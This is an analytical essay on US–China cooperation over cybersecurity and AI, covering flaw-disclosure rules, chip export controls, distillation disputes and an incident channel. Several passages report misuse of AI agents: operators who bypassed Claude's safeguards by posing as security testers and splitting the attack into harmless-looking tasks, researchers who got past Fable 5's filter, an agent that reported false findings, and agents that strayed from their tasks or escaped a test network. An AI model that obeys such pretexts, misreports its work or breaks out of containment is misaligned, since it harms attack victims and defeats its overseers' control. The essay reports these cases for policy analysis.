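OpenBSD's maintainers would hear about the flaw early in either country, but the countries differ in who else knows about it before a patch exists. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where the Chinese reports can go. One recipient is the national centre for responding to cyber emergencies, which gives partner organisations access to them. These include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor with links to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. Cary told The Record that it was as if American companies had to report flaws to CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence, and the government then told the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with CISA on the database.

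The evidence that China uses these reports in attacks is suggestive but incomplete. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws in the first year of the rules and thought the rules were a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The Ministry of State Security also has an older source, its own database, to which some 151 companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Its hackers would therefore still have plenty to use if China repealed the 2021 rules.

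China's Foreign Ministry says the rules are meant to prevent leaks and explicitly support telling foreign manufacturers directly, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The written rules do say this. But in 2021, engineers at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet relies on, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with the company because it had not told the industry ministry. Chinese engineers can still warn American manufacturers, but they are now unlikely to do so without also telling the ministry.

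The United States also keeps software flaws secret. When an American agency finds one, officials weigh in private whether to tell the manufacturer or keep it for spying. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret until its exploit leaked. Chinese companies must tell their government about flaws and American companies can choose whether to, but this difference would not have helped a Chinese hospital that WannaCry locked out of its files.

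### The pledge of 2015 and the accusations since

The two governments set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013. In May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended the group in protest.

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up regular talks on cybercrime, with a hotline. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, which neither country intended to give up.

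Security companies disagreed about whether China kept its 2015 pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the announcement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) found that successful break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen a great deal. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure had contributed. In late 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said publicly that China was well outside the limits of the agreement.

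So the pledge may have helped for a while, but it probably gets credit for a decline that had already begun. Its wording also made compliance hard to judge. A stolen jet engine design is useful to both an air force and a company that sells airliners, and an outsider who sees the theft cannot tell which one ordered it.

The accusations have continued. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security alleged that the NSA had attacked the country's national time centre, starting with staff phones in 2022. The ministry said damage there could have disrupted communications, finance and the power supply, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026, Trump accused China of "the largest compromise of election data in history". China called this baseless, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described its response as relatively restrained, a sign that Beijing wanted to protect the thaw in relations.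 La Nación (2026) reported that in September, shortly before the leaders met, American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and that Beijing rejected this as a smear while still calling for cooperation.

In 2014 an accusation ended the working group. In 2026 at least two accusations came within ten weeks of a summit, but the summit still went ahead and produced the incident channel. That is some progress, although it may have more to do with how much both presidents wanted the summit than with cybersecurity.

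### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out most of a spying campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

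The operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for a flaw and wrote an exploit. In Anthropic's example, Claude spent one to four hours on this and the first steps inside the network, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, and a person approved what to take out.

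Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of its requests, which reached several per second. The figure depends on what counts as work, since people still made the decisions that a court or a government would care about, such as whom to attack and what to steal. The agent also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

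Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said the next day that he was not familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking. He had a point about the evidence. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" about who the hackers were, but it neither explained how it had identified them nor named the targets, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Companies often withhold such details so that future attackers cannot learn from them. But this leaves readers in Beijing with only the word of an American company that publicly argues the United States must stay ahead in AI.

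### Mythos and who may use it

Five months later the dispute was about access to a defensive tool. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. The first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

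Glasswing had no Chinese members. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A think tank was a weak candidate, since Anthropic was choosing organisations that maintain important software. A Chinese bank or phone manufacturer would have had a better case, but Anthropic would probably have refused it too, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's own systems can also find them in other people's. Chinese users still benefit indirectly when Glasswing leads to a repair in Linux, because a server in Chengdu can install the same patch as one in Chicago, but they get no such help with software that is used mostly in China.

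The American government then restricted access much further than Anthropic had.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | about 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | the public (Fable 5); a few Glasswing members (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | nobody (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) |
| 26 June | approved US organisations (Mythos 5) |
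| 1 July | the public worldwide (Fable 5); Mythos 5 still limited |
| 6 October | vetted security teams, at three levels of access (Mythos 5.1 and others) |

The early June expansion added the power, water and health care sectors, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, institutions in allied countries such as Japan and South Korea had access, Fortune (2026) reported. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, while Fable 5, which blocks dangerous hacking requests, went to everyone.

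On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

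The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the test on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws. All those it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an incentive to find this result because it wanted to make Fable 5 available again. If the results are right, though, China already had any capability that the order kept from it.

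The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that Mythos 5 was still restricted to approved American users. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic was still working out with the government which other members could regain access.

The order affected allies more than China. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days. If Washington will suddenly cut off its allies' defenders, Chinese defenders can hardly expect to rely on an American tool. Chatham House also mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Chinese officials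 who believe those reports will see a company that denies them a defensive tool while helping the United States conduct offensive operations.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. The Amazon episode gives him some support on simple flaws, but it provides little evidence about flaws that had survived decades of expert review.

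### The Chinese warning about Claude Code

While Washington was deciding who could use Claude, a dispute began over how Claude Code treated users in China. By 30 June, critics were alleging that the tool contained hidden code that detected people in China, or people connecting through Chinese intermediaries, and added this information to its messages without telling them (OECD, *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users*, 2026). Claude is officially unavailable in China (ChinaTalk, *Claude Mythos*), so Anthropic had a reason to look for such users.

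Alibaba soon banned its employees from using Claude Code at work. On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database warned of a serious "backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which it said could send users' location and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. Li and Chen of Reuters, who reported the warning, dated Alibaba's ban to the week before the warning, although some later accounts reverse the order. Anthropic replied that the code was an experiment to prevent abuse, not a backdoor (McCann, 2026, *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*).

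"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a system, but the warning was about information going out, so the word was an exaggeration. Still, a company has good reason to object when a programming tool secretly reports where its staff are. Most of the warning was ordinary and useful. It listed the affected versions and advised users to uninstall them or upgrade to a release without the code.

But this is the same database that receives the two-day reports under the 2021 rules. An American company that wanted to warn China about a flaw would be writing to an office that publicly accused an American company of planting a backdoor and that passes reports to bodies with ties to Chinese intelligence.

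### Weaknesses in cryptography

In early December 2026, the American labs OpenAI and Anthropic faced a similar choice about who should know of weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They had told the US government, and the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

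Such a weakness can be harder to deal with than the flaw in OpenBSD. If an encryption method itself is flawed, no single maintainer can repair it, and everyone who uses it has to switch to another, which can take years. Until they do, anyone who understands the weakness may be able to read their secrets.

The NSA protects American communications and also breaks foreign ones. To Chinese officials, the arrangement must look much like the one American analysts criticise in China, where an intelligence service learns of a weakness before the people who need protection from it. The labs did have a choice about telling the government, and they apparently turned down the request to pause. But Washington would find it difficult to demand that China keep flaw reports from its spies while the NSA is asking to coordinate this research.

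The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, secrecy gives the US government a head start of unknown length, and both countries will eventually have to replace the same methods.

### Attribution when nobody gave an order

Attribution means working out who caused a cyber incident and whether they intended it. Investigators usually start with the machines and accounts the attacker used, then try to identify the people behind them, and then ask whether a government gave the orders. They compare the attacker's tools with those from earlier cases, look at the attacker's working hours and language, and consider who would want the stolen data.

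Agents make several of these clues less reliable, even when people are directing the agents. A large, skilful operation used to suggest a state, because few others could afford the experts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that skill no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. States, criminal gangs and lone individuals had all adopted the method of the 2025 espionage campaign. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had agents rewrite its malware whenever a security product recognised it, which also makes it harder to connect one attack with the next. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks, so anyone who traced the attacks to the account would have wrongly blamed that company.

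If an agent acts without orders, the last step can fail altogether. An investigator who asks why someone would attack a statistics office normally considers who could use the statistics. But when an agent has strayed from its task, the reason for the attack lies in that task, which may be as ordinary as a research question about medical spending. An intelligence service that has tapped the right telephones will hear nobody discussing the attack in advance, and it may take this as a sign of innocence or of good security, depending on what it already believes.

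The best evidence is usually in the developer's records, which show the agent's instructions and each step it took. Investigators who have them can often tell whether the agent was directed or went astray. But the records belong to a private company in the country under suspicion, and that country's government could have edited them or chosen which ones to hand over. With an open-weight model, the developer may have no records, because the agent can run on anyone's computers. An accident involving a Chinese open-weight model could therefore be harder to explain than one at an American lab, even if everyone on the Chinese side is telling the truth.

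### What the two countries could still share

The safest thing to share is a notice about a flaw that already has a patch. It would include the product's name, the affected and repaired versions, and whether anyone is using the flaw in attacks, but no exploit code. China's warning about Claude Code had nearly this form. A rival would learn very little from such a notice, since the patch is public anyway. It mainly helps the people who run hospitals and power stations decide which of many patches to install first. If a model can write an exploit in half an hour, a notice held in a ministry for two days is nearly useless, so notices would have to go out at the same time as the patch.

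Notices of this kind would cover only a small part of what AI is finding. By late May, Glasswing had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and fixing them had become the bottleneck, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and found that 202 of the findings, or 0.8%, had been fixed, and fewer than one in ten had reached the software's maintainers. The ledger doesn't describe the rest, for good reason, and neither government is likely to trust the other with a list of them.

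When a flaw has no patch, the governments would do better not to interfere with reporting. Researchers in both countries have long reported flaws directly to foreign manufacturers, and *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) argues that this benefits cybersecurity everywhere. China's treatment of Alibaba Cloud discourages such reports. American policy does too, since Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after Washington put them on its trade blacklist. Each government could publicly promise not to punish researchers for telling a manufacturer first. Each would give up little by doing so and would not need to negotiate, although China would have to loosen its two-day rule for its promise to be credible.

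Criminal cases are harder because the two governments have to agree on who is a criminal. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considers cooperation against misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to start. In one break-in described in Anthropic's September report, criminals used AI agents for nearly all of the work and exposed the data of about 200 of a software company's customers. Gangs like this take data wherever they find it and could easily hit both countries at once, which gives both a reason to cooperate. But in March 2025, the United States charged several employees of the Chinese company i-Soon with hacking at the direction of Chinese intelligence, and China rejected the allegations. If Washington sent Beijing its evidence against such a company, it might be giving that evidence to the company's client. The two governments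 could begin with gangs in third countries that have victims in both, and exchange only what the other side needs to stop the attack, such as the addresses of the machines involved.

Defensive methods are probably the most useful thing to share, if the two sides choose them carefully. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest exchanging ways of testing models before release and of keeping them inside safe environments, without bargaining or discussing Chinese access to American models. Some of this is risky to share, because a developer can train a model on the same hacking exercises that measure how dangerous a model is, and a detailed account of how a filter works helps people get around it. Methods for containing agents are a better choice. If OpenAI told Chinese developers how its agents got out of their test network in July and which alarms its staff ignored, a Chinese lab could close the same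 gaps without getting any better at attacking others.

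## Handling chip controls and the fear of containment

If American labs showed Chinese developers how to contain AI agents, they would be helping those developers run strong agents safely, while American export controls try to keep the same developers from having such agents at all. The US government treats safety cooperation and export controls as separate policies, but many people in Beijing doubt that they are.

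### How the controls work and where they stand

Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and more to run agents for customers. Most of the best chips for this come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and the machines that make them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the restrictions are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power, or "compute", they need for frontier models, for both civilian and military use.

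The controls on chipmaking machines work slowly. A factory without the newest machines can still make AI chips, but it has to use an older process that fits less computing power onto each chip. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, is limited to these older processes, according to the research group Epoch AI. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data.

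For years, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. Its engineers could log in from Beijing without any chip entering China. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap in the controls on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Compute counts as significant above 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of a few years ago, scores about 15,800, so a data centre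 can rent out the equivalent of roughly 760 of them to these companies without passing the limit. That is enough for a university group but far less than a frontier model needs. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a large job across several small sites.

| Export | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies | banned |
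| Nvidia's older H200 chips to approved customers in China | licences possible since January, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Advanced chips to foreign data centres serving Chinese companies | licence needed above the limit since 19 November |
| Advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | licence needed since 19 November, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers |
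| Chipmaking machines to China | restricted since October 2022 |

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule is in force, but much of its effect is still to come.

After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 his administration began to consider applications one by one. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

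More export controls followed after Shenzhen. On 24 November, the Commerce Department announced it was adding seven companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who need a licence for American technology and are normally refused one. They were a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six affiliates of Megaspeed, a data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out that the department did not say any of them had done so.

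### What the gap between data centres shows

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the compute at one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite photographs, because a building's chips can only use as much electricity as its cooling can handle. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

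Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their range for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, so it could have anywhere from about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, even if their figure for Colossus 2 is exact. They also think that two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, though neither would change the comparison much.

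This is good evidence that China has no single site on the scale of the largest American one. It is much weaker evidence of how much compute Chinese companies have altogether, because it leaves out what they rent abroad. They have access to the equivalent of about a million H100s through foreign clouds this year, or about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian site relaying a South China Morning Post report. The same report forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it appeared three weeks before the Commerce Department announced its new rule.

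The chip controls explain only part of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of compute at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Cottier and Bye blame the controls for Huawei's lag, and they are probably right about much of it, since Huawei is weakest in memory and manufacturing. But the software for Chinese chips is also unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and the controls did not cause that problem.

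Beijing also restricts imports of American chips. It approved the first H200 imports only in August, case by case, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Some of the shortage in China is therefore its own choice, made to give Chinese chipmakers a market. The effect of the American controls can't be isolated because nobody knows how much compute China would have built without them.

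The 14-to-one gap between the largest sites has also not produced a similar gap between models. The best Chinese models trail American ones by some months. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference by renting chips abroad, learning from American models and designing models that need less compute. Z.ai, for instance, says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size.

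This seems to be getting harder. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). If they are right, the November rule could give American defenders some extra months before a Chinese model that anyone can download matches a dangerous American one. It would do little about the Chinese models that people have already downloaded.

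### The dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distill American models secretly and on a huge scale.

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models. On 22 July, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it. He said the company had a "sophisticated internal platform" for this and kept changing how it accessed Claude to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which belong to the banned Blackwell line, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The headline *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) states this allegation as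 fact.

Kratsios said that the government had information, but he presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly pointed this out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). They also disagreed about whether the dates fit. Because of the June suspension, Moonshot would have had less than three weeks with Fable 5 before releasing K3, which may be long enough to improve a nearly finished model but is hardly long enough to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

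The best public evidence against Moonshot dates from February, when Anthropic said it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to the company, through hundreds of fraudulent accounts that concentrated on abilities such as coding and using tools. This makes it quite plausible that Moonshot distilled Claude at some point. But Anthropic is a competitor, and its February figures are not evidence about Fable 5, which came out in June.

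A less direct clue emerged in November, when one of Reuters' sources said Z.ai's next flagship model was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. If so, Z.ai must have been counting on distillation. That supports the general American complaint, though not the particular one about K3.

Bessent followed Kratsios by threatening financial sanctions and additions to the Entity List. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that harmed Chinese interests, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). Washington has since put an Alibaba subsidiary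 on the Entity List, but for reasons related to chips. Moonshot was not among the seven companies it added in November.

Both governments mostly left out a safety argument about distillation. A model trained on Claude's answers may learn Claude's skill at running long tasks without learning its refusals, so distillation could spread capable agents faster than it spreads their safeguards. American officials presented distillation as theft, which gave Beijing no reason to discuss it as anything else.

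### What each side says it fears

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, considers this Beijing's biggest concern. In a July speech, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expected Xi to seek a limit on American restrictions to keep competition from turning into broader containment (Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*).

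American statements have given Beijing plenty of reason to fear containment. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that the best chips were not for sale to "our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who supports safety talks, hopes that they will produce agreements that "place some constraints on China's development of AI". He would accept modest limits on American models in return, but a nervous reader in Beijing will remember the constraints on China.

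Even the administration's vocabulary is a problem, because "super intelligence" now refers both to technology that the two countries should make safe together and to technology that China is not allowed to have. In September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In November, the Commerce Department issued a press release about foreign access to "American Super Intelligence Technology".

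Washington's main fear, based on experience, is that China wants safety talks as a way to get chips. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation hoped to get export controls lifted, according to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Some Americans also fear that China would use the talks to slow American companies down. American companies have the strongest models, so any limit on those models would indeed affect them first. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI".

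Beijing is right that the chip controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI. Its case that the safety talks serve the same purpose is weaker, because the Americans have proposed only that the two sides tell each other about serious incidents and compare ways of testing models, and neither would slow a Chinese lab by much. Washington is right that Beijing wants the controls lifted, but China agreed to the incident channel without getting that. There is little sign so far that China has used the talks to slow American companies.

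### Whether trust has to come first

*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) offers a cultural explanation for why the two countries share so many worries about AI but do so little about them. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues that Western governments think rules, mechanisms and transparency can gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperating. When an American proposes an inspection to build confidence, a Chinese official may therefore think the American is asking for cooperation before the necessary trust exists.

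This probably describes a real habit, and it would explain why Chinese statements discuss the state of the relationship at such length before they get to AI. But it is a poor predictor of Chinese behaviour. China signed the 2015 hacking pledge during a dispute over hacking. In July 2026 it was threatening countermeasures over Kimi K3, and two months later it agreed to set up an incident channel with the government it had threatened.

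Americans also make trust a condition when the subject is sensitive enough. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone limits on releasing models until regular exchanges have restored "a minimum level of trust". On large commitments, this is very close to the Chinese position as Xiao describes it.

A simpler explanation is that China has more to lose from openness. A country under export controls has good reason to hide how many chips it has, where they are and how it got them. The United States has less to hide about its chips, because nobody is trying to take them away. If this is why Chinese officials are cautious, friendlier language will not help much, and cooperation should begin with work that reveals nothing about compute. Xiao herself comes close to this view when she recommends narrow technical work, such as exchanging information about AI failures, whose purpose would be "not to establish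 trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

### Trading chips for safety commitments

Singer uses the term "chips for safety" for a deal in which the United States eases its controls on advanced chips in return for China committing to stronger safety measures. He wants Washington to reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy, Schonander and Thorbecke also reject such bargains.

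Trading looser chip controls for Chinese commitments would give China compute and some relief from the fear of containment. The United States would get commitments that it has no other obvious way to obtain, and its chipmakers would regain a large market. The concession may also lose value as Huawei improves, which gives Washington some reason to offer it soon. But this reason is limited, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

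The exchange is also uneven. The United States cannot take back chips it has delivered, and they will be useful for years, whereas China could break a promise to test its agents without anyone outside noticing. Three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. China would use some of that compute to run more and stronger agents, which could undermine the purpose of a safety agreement.

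Trading chip access for safety rules would also give China a reason to hold back safety measures. If Beijing could exchange a rule on agents for chips, an official who proposed adopting the rule for China's own benefit would be giving up leverage. At present, Chinese regulators can tighten their rules without being accused of weakening China's bargaining position.

Washington has already eased the controls once without asking for any commitment on AI safety. It opened the way for H200 sales after a summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia, and attached security conditions to the licences. Beijing then limited how many of the chips could be imported. China therefore seems to want the controls lifted more than it wants the chips themselves, at least inside the country, and offering a few more shipments in exchange for safety commitments might achieve less than supporters expect.

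Neither meeting this autumn brought such a trade closer. In the New York talks in September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the table (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and Xi made no breakthrough on chips in Shenzhen either (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026).

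### Keeping the two subjects apart

People who disagree about chip controls can support the same safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks and discussed elsewhere, if at all. McGuire, who wants much tighter controls, also thinks the talks should leave them out. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington should not use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do or to press China to give up open-weight models, a condition that matters to Beijing.

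The United States gains most from this arrangement because it keeps its chip controls and still hears about dangerous incidents. China gets the same warnings, and a place as one of the two powers that manage the technology, but it has to keep talking politely to a government that is restricting its companies. The arrangement lasts only as long as Beijing thinks the warnings are worth continuing those talks.

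Keeping chip controls out of the AI talks worked in September. Greer excluded chips on 20 September, and within a week both governments had announced the dialogue and the channel. The approach faced a much harder test in November, because Washington tightened the controls three days before the leaders met. The Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. Xi met Trump anyway, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The Shenzhen meeting produced less on AI than the September talks had, but there is no way to tell whether the chip rule was the reason.

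The separation between the controls and the talks is also weaker than it sounds. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent heads the Treasury and also leads the AI talks, so his counterpart, He Lifeng, is being asked to believe that an official who wants to slow China's AI industry through the rule only wants to keep it safe in the talks.

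Agent safety and chip controls are most likely to conflict over incident reports. Suppose that one of Moonshot's agents, running on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand, broke into the network of a hospital in Ohio. A useful report to Washington would include where the agent ran and how to shut it off. Under the November rule, the data centre could lose its supply of chips and Moonshot could lose its compute because of that report. Moonshot would have a strong reason to hide the incident, including from its own government.

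Washington could deal with this by promising not to use incident reports to enforce export controls. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Washington's promise would be hard to get past Congress, and a Chinese company might not believe it. But without it, chip controls will remain a problem for incident reporting even if the two governments leave them off the agenda.

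### Holding back new restrictions before talks

Xiao made a more modest proposal in September. She asked Washington to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and did not ask it to lift any controls.

China would gain a calmer meeting, and its officials would avoid the embarrassment of shaking hands days after a new restriction. The United States would give up very little, since a rule issued three weeks later restricts nearly as much. Delay would weaken a restriction somewhat, because buyers who hear it is coming can stock up. The larger problem is how often the leaders now meet. A 30-day pause before each of their four meetings planned for 2026 would have kept Washington from issuing new restrictions for nearly four months of the year.

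Washington may not want to give up the habit either. Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before he meets the Chinese, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. The story links the November timing to domestic pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the administration was also divided, and that Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. So the rule may have had more to do with a scandal in Washington than with Shenzhen. Chinese officials could not be sure of that, which is a good argument for Xiao's advice.

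Washington did not follow Xiao's advice this autumn. Shortly before Xi's visit in September, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, although this was not itself a restriction. In November, Washington imposed new restrictions before the second meeting, as Xiao had warned against. Both meetings went ahead, so new restrictions do not necessarily stop talks between presidents who want to meet. Exchanges between working-level experts are easier to disrupt. A Chinese engineer due to compare containment methods with Americans could easily have the trip cancelled when new restrictions are announced.

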